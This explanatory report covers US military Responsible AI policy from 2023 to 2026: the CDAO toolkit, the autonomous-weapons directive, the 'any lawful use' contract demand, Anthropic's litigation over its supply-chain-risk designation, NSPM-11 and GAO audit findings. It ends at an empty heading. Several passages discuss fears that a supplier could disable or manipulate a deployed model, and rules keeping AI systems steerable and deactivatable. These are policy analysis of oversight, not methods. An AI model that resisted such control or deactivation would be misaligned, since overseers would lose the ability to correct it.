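The CDAO announced its Responsible AI Toolkit on November 14, 2023, according to Akin's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). Anyone working on a Pentagon AI project can use it, whether the project is a large purchasing programme or a tool that one person is building for their own unit. It consists of a long list of questions, arranged by project stage, and a catalogue of software that can help answer them. The questions are based partly on the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets. The catalogue had more than 70 tools in February 2024, according to slides in the Department of Defense's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, and most of those in the first version were existing open-source programs.

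The central assessment is called SHIELD, after the initials of its six activities. A team sets the foundations by finding the laws and risks that apply, hones these into things it can measure, improves the design, evaluates progress, logs its decisions, and detects problems after the system enters use. The team should settle questions labeled "Gate" before it moves to the next stage.

The gates are less strict than they sound. In the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the CDAO describes the whole process as voluntary, without any "legal or policy authority", so a project that leaves a gate unsettled has only gone against a recommendation. Each project also has to decide what counts as settling a gate, because the first version did not supply most of the thresholds. For example, a gate might call for acceptable error rates without specifying what rate is acceptable. Leaving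 this open is reasonable, since a tolerable rate for sorting invoices would be far too high for a weapon, but it means that the people in a hurry to finish a project set its standards.

The Department of Defense says the web version does not store users' answers. Each team downloads its own record as a file. This protects sensitive information, but the CDAO cannot use the website to find out which projects completed the assessment or what the results were.

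The CDAO has since renamed it the AI Assurance Toolkit but still bases it on the AI ethical principles and describes it as a resource for self-evaluation.

### A worked example: finding lorries in drone video

In the earlier hypothetical example, a program finds military lorries in drone video of a desert. The project begins with intake, and the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists the questions for this stage. The team looks up similar projects and their failures, and works out which laws and policies apply. It names a senior person accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks. It must describe the intended use and its limits, such as pointing out possible lorries to an analyst, in daylight, in open desert. It also decides which of the program's outputs need a person's approval. Finally, it checks whether the project has permission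 to proceed.

The next step is a risk assessment. For each risk, the Department of Defense asks how likely and how serious it is, whether the team will avoid, reduce, transfer or accept it, and how much risk will remain afterwards. The team then writes "Statements of Concern", which can be as short as a sentence. One for this project might read, "The program will mistake farm lorries for military ones." Another could be that users will adapt the system for new purposes, a concern listed in the Department of Defense's *Examples of Statements of Concern*. The suggested response is to appoint someone to watch for such uses and assess the risk of each. The team updates its statements throughout the rest of the project as it learns more.

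Before building anything, the team has to decide which mistakes matter most. Suppose the test video contains 100 military lorries. On a strict setting, the program flags 60 vehicles, and 57 of them are military lorries. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 95%, but its recall, the share of the lorries that it finds, is only 57%. On a looser setting, it flags 180 vehicles, of which 90 are military lorries, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 50%. An analyst who checks every flag may prefer the looser setting, because dismissing a false alarm takes her a few seconds. But if officers relied on the same list to plan an air strike, half the vehicles on it would not be military lorries. The Department of Defense leaves the choice between types of error to the teams, but asks them to consider the consequences of each.

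At the same stage, the team records how it collected the video, whether some kinds of vehicle are too rare in it, who labelled the lorries and whether anyone could confirm the labels. It puts the answers on a "data card", a short document that describes a dataset for later users. If the labels are poor, the team should consider whether the data are good enough to go on to development. It also has to ask whether AI is suitable for the task, and whether a tool without AI could do the job. If AI is unsuitable, the project should end at this stage, when little work would be lost.

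If a company will supply the software, the team next considers the contract. The Department of Defense's list of points to settle includes access for auditing the model, responsibility for failures and a budget for monitoring. The monitoring budget addresses one of the gaps that the Defense Innovation Unit found in 2022.

The team then tests the program, first in parts and then as a whole. The Department of Defense asks whether the team has tested it against natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, corrupted data, changes in conditions over time and human error. For the lorry finder, this could mean adding dust to the images, putting netting over the vehicles and changing the season. The toolkit calls this "robustness", a word the department had removed from the reliability principle in 2020.

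Another pair of tests helps show when the program may be unreliable. Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong. Out-of-distribution detection compares new images with those used in training and gives a warning when they differ too much, as they would if somebody flew the drone over a forest. The warning helps only if the person who sees it knows how to respond. The CDAO uses object detection as an example to explain these tools, and connects them to the part of the "governable" principle about detecting unintended consequences. They also partly serve the purpose of the Board's phrase "domain of use", which the 2020 edits also removed.

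Before deployment, the team tests the program on the equipment that soldiers will use, trains them to recognise its errors and sets up a way to report failures. The Department of Defense also asks what protects whistleblowers and, where appropriate, how people affected by the system can seek redress, although the principles require neither whistleblower protection nor redress.

Once the program is in use, the Department of Defense tells the team to keep checking its performance, to have a procedure for shutting it down or returning to an earlier version, and to set conditions for retiring it. The department's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* adds the question of who decides when to deactivate it, which is useful because officers might otherwise each assume that someone else will do it.

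By the end, a careful team has a list of concerns, a risk assessment, cards describing its data and model, test results and a log of incidents. An investigator could learn a lot from these records after an accident. But the power to stop the project comes from outside the toolkit. The senior person in charge can cancel it, and an authorizing official can refuse the "authority to operate" that the system needs, although that official looks mainly at security. If the lorry finder becomes part of a weapon, much stronger rules may apply.

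### Directive 3000.09

Those rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a revision of the 2012 Directive 3000.09 that Hicks approved on January 25, 2023. Writing for the department, Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core of the policy had not changed. But the new version reprints all five AI ethical principles, which did not yet exist in 2012.

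The directive classifies weapons according to who selects the target:

| Type of weapon | What it does | Illustration | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | A homing missile fired at a tank that the operator chose | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can intervene before damage becomes unacceptable | A ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles | Not for certain defensive uses against equipment; otherwise usually yes |
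| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Drones released to attack any radar in a valley | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The definition of a "specific target group" settles many borderline cases. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank is a class of targets. "Any radar in a valley" is also a class, so the commander's hundred drones from the earlier example are autonomous weapons and need senior approval.

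The lorry finder would probably not need the review. If it only sorts video for analysts, it is not a weapon system and the directive does not cover it. If it is part of an armed drone but only points out possible targets for an operator to select, the drone is semi-autonomous. Such weapons are exempt on the reasoning that a person still makes the decision. That decision is a weaker safeguard when the person has twenty seconds and a screen full of flagged vehicles. To reduce this risk, the directive requires trained operators and readily understandable controls for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

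An autonomous weapon that needs the review goes through it twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials check the design and the testing plans. For example, the weapon must be designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or get instructions from an operator. In the second, they look for evidence that the weapon works against a realistic enemy and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it does something unintended. Lawyers examine the weapon both times. Under the directive's flow chart, the department may not develop or field the weapon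 without the officials' approval.

None of the other procedures ends in such an order, which, unlike a worksheet, binds the armed services even when they badly want the weapon.

In the senior review, officials must verify before development that plans exist to make any AI in the weapon consistent with the five principles and the 2022 plan. Before fielding, they must verify that the AI's deployment and use will be consistent with both. Under the directive, the principles also apply to AI in every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, including those that skip the senior review, and commanders must follow them when using these weapons. The directive contains the full text of the principles, so they would remain there even if a Secretary withdrew the 2020 memorandum.

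Consistency is hard to verify when the standard is "appropriate levels of judgment". The directive partly addresses this by assigning the CDAO and the research office to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles, which implies that reviewers did not yet have a full set in January 2023. It also defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The three officials therefore have a good deal of discretion.

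Officials hoped to extend the requirement beyond weapons. In slides from February 2024, the toolkit's chief architect described Directive 3000.09 as a "pathfinder" for similar requirements in other policies. The architect also presented the toolkit as a way for projects to prepare for a senior review. A team that had completed the voluntary assessment would have most of its paperwork ready for the compulsory one.

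The directive allows the Deputy Secretary to waive the two rounds of approval for "urgent military need" if any of the senior reviewers requests it. The duties to test the weapon and follow the principles would still apply, but the waiver would remove the reviews in which officials were supposed to confirm that those duties had been met.

It is unclear how often anyone has used the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for those that did. On January 30, 2023, five days after the new version took effect, an official told campaigners at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons. Human Rights Watch objected to this secrecy in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023)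 and asked who decides whether a weapon needs a review.

The directive answers that question only in part. The services must submit weapons that require approval, and a working group of officials will advise them if they ask, but each service first judges for itself whether its weapon requires approval. It makes a similar judgment when it modifies a weapon, which needs a new review if the algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. If engineers retrain a weapon's AI every few weeks, a series of small changes could add up to a different weapon without any one of them being obviously substantial.

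Human Rights Watch also complained, correctly, that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons. Its purpose is instead to set a procedure for deciding which weapons the United States may build, on the assumption that some will be acceptable.

### Other states and other agencies

The United States offered a similar approach to other governments in February 2023, in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department described it as a set of "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. The text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls on states to "minimize unintended bias", as the Pentagon's second principle does, and to keep military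 AI within a responsible human chain of command. States that endorse the declaration should also ensure their systems comply with international law, test them rigorously and train the people who use them.

*U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin, 2024) reported that the number had reached 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024, and the participants planned three working groups. A government that endorsed the declaration and then ignored it would face embarrassment at most. The lack of obligations probably made the declaration easier to sign, so the number of endorsements is weak evidence of how many armed forces changed what they did.

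President Joe Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, on October 24, 2024. His 2023 executive order on AI had required it, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), and it covered intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House called it the first guidance on governing AI and managing its risks in national security missions. An accompanying document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained the detailed rules.

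Unlike the five principles, the Framework prohibited particular uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to profile, target or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, and they could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a President's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A second category, "high-impact" uses, remained legal but needed additional safeguards, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI*. This division was close to the sorting by risk that the Board had proposed and the Defense Innovation Unit had found missing.

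An official can apply a prohibition more easily than a principle, because she only has to decide whether a proposed use is on a list of banned uses. The lists still left room for argument, since an agency that tracked a protester could say it had another reason too. President Donald Trump later replaced the memorandum.

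## The change of policy to "any lawful use", 2025–2026

The Defense Department began changing its own AI policy ten months before President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026. In August 2025 it moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, into the office of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO remained in charge of Responsible AI, but within an office whose main business is developing new technology.

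The same conflict of interest existed in 2020, when the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center both led the drive to use more AI and judged whether the department followed its principles. But Michael came to hold an unusual number of roles. His post already made him one of the three officials who, under Directive 3000.09, approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Within months he was also responsible for a board that could waive the department's internal rules, and was negotiating with a supplier that wanted to keep its own rules.

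### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) set out its new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, in a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. He wanted an "AI-first" force and chose seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to lead the way. One would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

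Much of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The CDAO would rank projects by speed and impact. Future funding would depend mainly on how much people used a system and how it affected their missions. Hegseth did not order a similar count of errors or accidents. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend.

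There are reasonable arguments for moving quickly. The Defense Innovation Unit had found that even its light ethics process took a lot of staff time, and an analyst with a year-old model may well make worse judgments than one with the current model. But 30 days leaves little time for the testing that the "reliable" principle requires, and a new model can fail in ways the old one did not.

Hegseth also told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He directed Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive "non-statutory requirements". His list of possible "blockers" included test and evaluation, as well as authorizations to operate, the security approvals a system needs before it can be used.

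Neither the five AI ethical principles nor Directive 3000.09 is statutory, so the strategy, taken literally, lets the board waive both. The directive reserves waivers of its weapons reviews to the Deputy Secretary, and a lawyer could argue that the board's general power should not override this specific one. But Hegseth made no exception for the directive, and he outranks the deputy who approved it. He also did not require the board to publish or explain its waivers, whereas an agency head who waives part of the Common Rule normally has to do both.

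The passage on Responsible AI is a single paragraph near the end, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth said the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and that its models must be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

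Until then, Responsible AI had set duties for the department itself, such as training staff, testing systems and keeping records. Hegseth's two demands concern how suppliers train their models and what they let customers do with them. The demand for objectivity also differs from the "equitable" principle, which is about unintended bias. Hegseth was worried about opinions that a company had put into its model on purpose. The department could pursue both aims, but he mentioned only the second.

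Finally, he instructed the CDAO to make all existing AI policy guidance consistent with the memorandum. He never mentioned the five principles, so the CDAO had to decide whether they conflicted with his orders. A requirement for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" is compatible with almost any strategy, which may be one reason nobody needed to withdraw it.

### What the clause changes

Hegseth left the wording of the clause to the acquisition office and did not define "lawful". The department's lawyers would normally decide first whether a use is legal. A supplier that disagreed could go to a court or a contract appeals board, but only if it knew how the department was using its product.

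Unlike the contract language Shanahan proposed in 2020, the clause is mandatory and takes away a company's right to set its own limits.

The clause doesn't authorise the department to do anything illegal, and it leaves internal policy in place. But a use can break that policy and still be lawful. If an officer put a supplier's model into an autonomous weapon that had skipped its senior review, he would breach Directive 3000.09 and his superiors could discipline him, but the supplier would struggle to show that the use was unlawful. Under this clause, any limit stricter than the law depends on officials who can also waive or rewrite it.

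### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The policy's main test was a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

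In the autumn of 2025, before Hegseth issued his strategy, the department told Anthropic that a new deployment on GenAI.mil would require it to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Michael from December to early March.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. His main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". In a hypothetical case, an agency legally buys records of where people's phones have been. A human analyst has time to follow only a few of those people, but a model could compile a profile of everyone in the records, and each step might be lawful.

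These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts to Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since he would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other. On February 26 Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

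The next afternoon Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A formal determination followed on March 3. Within days the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

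### The arguments on each side

The government's main argument was that military policy should be under democratic control. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the people who command them but not Amodei. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If every supplier set its own limits, an officer planning an operation with a dozen AI products would have to know a dozen sets of terms, and disputes over their meaning would tend to arise in emergencies. Michael said this had nearly happened. In his account, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its limits.

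Michael also argued that relying on Anthropic was dangerous. In a memorandum of March 2, he wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He became more suspicious when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

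Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product and did not want to run operations. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He said the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing will fail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the telephone call that Michael took as a demand for approval was part of an offer to allow exceptions. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

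Anthropic and the Defense Department were closer on autonomous weapons than their language suggested. If Claude is too unreliable to select and attack targets by itself, a weapon that relied on it to do so should fail the review under Directive 3000.09. They mostly disagreed about who should apply that test, and Anthropic had reason to want a limit that the department could not waive alone. Anthropic's argument about reliability would weaken as the models improved.

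Surveillance is a harder case. The government can fairly say that Congress should close any gaps in privacy law, and that a company should not make that choice for the whole country. Anthropic can answer that it does not have to sell its product for such work in the meantime. Under either position, the Pentagon could buy another company's model, as Anthropic accepted.

### Two designations and two courts

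The litigation therefore concerns what Hegseth did beyond ending the business relationship. He had relied on two statutes. One, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military systems through global suppliers. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California on March 9.

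The first court decisions conflicted. The government lost an early ruling in California and appealed, but the appeals court paused the appeal in April to wait for the case in Washington, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). In Washington, the judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the department reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3. Anthropic challenged that as well.

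On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on nearly every claim. She found that Michael's memorandum was the government's entire rationale, and that he had written it after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for this criticism violated the First Amendment. She also held that the company should have had a chance to respond before the designation, and that section 3252 did not let Hegseth stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

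Some of her best evidence came from the government's conduct. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. These actions are hard to reconcile with Michael's description of an "unacceptable" threat, although a buyer may want a product badly and still worry about depending on it. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers who analysed the ruling, noted that it was a final judgment and cancelled the designation under section 3252.

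Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The company's motives are irrelevant, he wrote, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

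| | Designation under section 3252 | Exclusion under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who sabotages, maliciously alters or otherwise subverts a system | "Any person" who manipulates a product, whatever the motive |
| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, September 25, 2026 |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
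| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had it first | Having it afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Exclusion remains in force |

The courts applied different statutes, which explains part of the conflict, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The difference in statutes does not explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since Hegseth announced his reasons once and made both decisions within days. The majority treated the refusal as a commercial act that had consequences. Lin considered the insults, the timing and the breadth of the ban, and concluded that Hegseth meant to make an example of a critic.

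The courts also looked at different kinds of control over Claude. Lin relied on uncontested evidence that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Both points are correct. Claude could not have stopped working during an operation in the way Michael feared, but the department does depend on what a supplier puts into the next model. Hegseth's 30-day target increases that dependence because it leaves testers less time to find what has changed.

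Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to involve deception because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". In her view, the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

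Her warning is persuasive even for readers who accept the majority's definition. Most software companies can change how their next version works, so an act that ignores motive could cover a large share of the Pentagon's suppliers. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, made a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), complaining of new uncertainty for contractors. It had already joined a brief supporting Anthropic. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind.

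On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that in the meantime the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

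Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic eight years after Google staff protested against Project Maven. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another. The 2018 petitioners had wanted Google to leave a military project, whereas Anthropic wanted to continue its military work under two conditions but lost that work.

### Agreements with other suppliers

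Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a message to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". The government later cited this message in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Lin found no sign that officials had known of it when they made the designation.

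In May 2026 the department reached agreements with eight AI companies. Its negotiators had good reason to insist on "any lawful use" language, because the strategy already required it in all AI service contracts by July. A company could accept the clause and still build safeguards into its model, but a safeguard that blocked a lawful order would soon raise the same dispute. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon about its dealings with AI suppliers, but a single senator cannot compel a reply. Outsiders may learn little about the terms of the agreements unless a committee demands them or another contract goes to court.

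### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026, while both of Anthropic's cases were pending. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces, and organises its policy under four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies should bring in AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to using it.
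- **Adaptation:** they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where no commercial product is suitable.
- **Assurance:** their systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and no company may be able to disable them.
- **Accountability:** they may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

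The accountability pillar bans "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. This does not resolve Anthropic's concern, because Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law permits.

NSPM-11 also rescinds Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the Framework and its list of banned uses. The public text has no equivalent to the ban on removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons. Trump ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days. Either could restore some of the old bans.

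EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promised that faster adoption would come with responsible use. Outsiders cannot use the memorandum to enforce that promise because, like President Clinton's memorandum on secret research, it ends by saying that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

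The memorandum's rules for suppliers appear to draw on the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, but must report each one in writing to two of the President's senior assistants within 30 days.

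The rule against remote interference is a sensible precaution, and a contract clause to that effect would have addressed much of what Michael said he feared. Section 3252 required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered. Katsas was more forgiving under the 2018 act, accepting that the Secretary could make "a clean break" and avoid a slow inquiry into every use of Claude.

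The termination rule is much vaguer. Trump did not explain how many incidents make a pattern, or whether declining a contract term counts as conduct. NSPM-11 doesn't use the phrase "any lawful use", so refusing the clause would not automatically violate the memorandum. But a company that wanted to keep its other federal contracts would have to guess how much it could safely refuse.

### Directive 3000.09 and the status of the five principles

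Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. He wanted the new version to make the department adopt AI deliberately and keep it under commanders' control, and he told Hegseth to review the directive every year. He did not say whether to keep the senior reviews, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the reprinted principles. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update or what it changes.

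There were good reasons to revise the directive. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating its definitions, because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with models that change every few months, but they would also make the directive less stable, since each review would give officials another chance to drop a requirement that had become inconvenient.

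The update matters more for the principles than anything Hegseth wrote in January. Neither his strategy nor NSPM-11 withdraws, replaces or reaffirms the principles. The order rescinding guidance associated with NSM-25 probably does not cover them, because Esper adopted them more than four years before Biden signed that memorandum. The CDAO's renamed toolkit still refers to them, but they have the most force in the 2023 directive, where they are part of the senior review of autonomous weapons.

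NSPM-11 does cover some of the same ground:

| Principle of 2020 | Nearest provision in NSPM-11 | What is missing or different |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" | Attached to civil liberties and privacy, with no general duty of judgment and care |
| Equitable | No use of AI to "embed ideological bias" | Nothing on unintended bias |
| Traceable | Training in what AI can and cannot do | No requirement for auditable methods, data sources or documentation |
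| Reliable | Systems must be "reliable" and "robust", with testing | Robustness includes performance outside intended conditions |
| Governable | Systems must be "steerable" and "controllable" | Corrective action "as needed", with no explicit power to deactivate |

Trump's text on reliability is in one respect closer to the Defense Innovation Board's proposal than to the version the department adopted, because it restores and defines the word "robustness". The main losses are in the provisions on traceability and unintended bias. An official who wants auditable records or a check for unintended bias can still cite the 2020 principles, but a colleague who wants to move faster can cite newer orders from the Secretary and the President that require neither.

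## What government auditors found

The Pentagon was behind on its Responsible AI programme even before the orders of 2026. The evidence comes from GAO, which works for Congress, and the Defense Department's Inspector General, who works inside the department with some legal independence. Both can examine documents, question officials and publish their findings, but neither can make the department act on them.

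GAO published the most detailed audit on October 14, 2026. A Senate committee had asked for it in its report on the 2025 defense authorization bill, to find out how the department was carrying out and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), so it began under President Biden and ended under President Trump. The auditors read the department's records, interviewed officials and surveyed ten "components", the Pentagon's word for its services, agencies and commands.

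### Unfinished tasks

In April 2026, nearly four years after the department published its 2022 plan, the CDAO's records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort (about 45%) as incomplete.

The department had expected to be much further along. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article on a small website, compares GAO's count with the targets in a department management plan, which were 56% of the tasks by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. Federal fiscal years end on September 30, so in April 2026 the department was still one task short of its September 2024 goal. To meet the 2026 goal, it would have had to finish 19 more tasks in less than six months.

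However, this tally counts every task equally. Naming an official to lead on Responsible AI, which the components did early, counts as much as developing a way to test an algorithm. The percentage would be the same whether the 29 unfinished tasks were the hardest in the plan or the least useful.

GAO also found that the CDAO had counted finished tasks but had not developed any measure of whether Responsible AI was being put into practice, according to Bureaucracy Times. The CDAO's toolkit is little help in measuring this because teams do not share their assessments, so the office could finish all 64 tasks without knowing how many projects had changed.

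### Seven empty posts

A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that only three were filled as of February 2026. GAO did not specify which three, so it is unclear whether the division had an ethicist.

CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring after its move in August 2025.

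The department had 378 reported AI use cases in February 2026, or 126 for each of the division's three people. That ratio overstates the shortage, because the services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work on their own projects. But they depend on the division for guidance, and officials in the survey said better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that three was "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

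The division also has two jobs that can conflict. According to CDAO officials, it is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers so that the department can adopt AI faster. Its three staff members have to divide their time between the two.

### The council that stopped meeting

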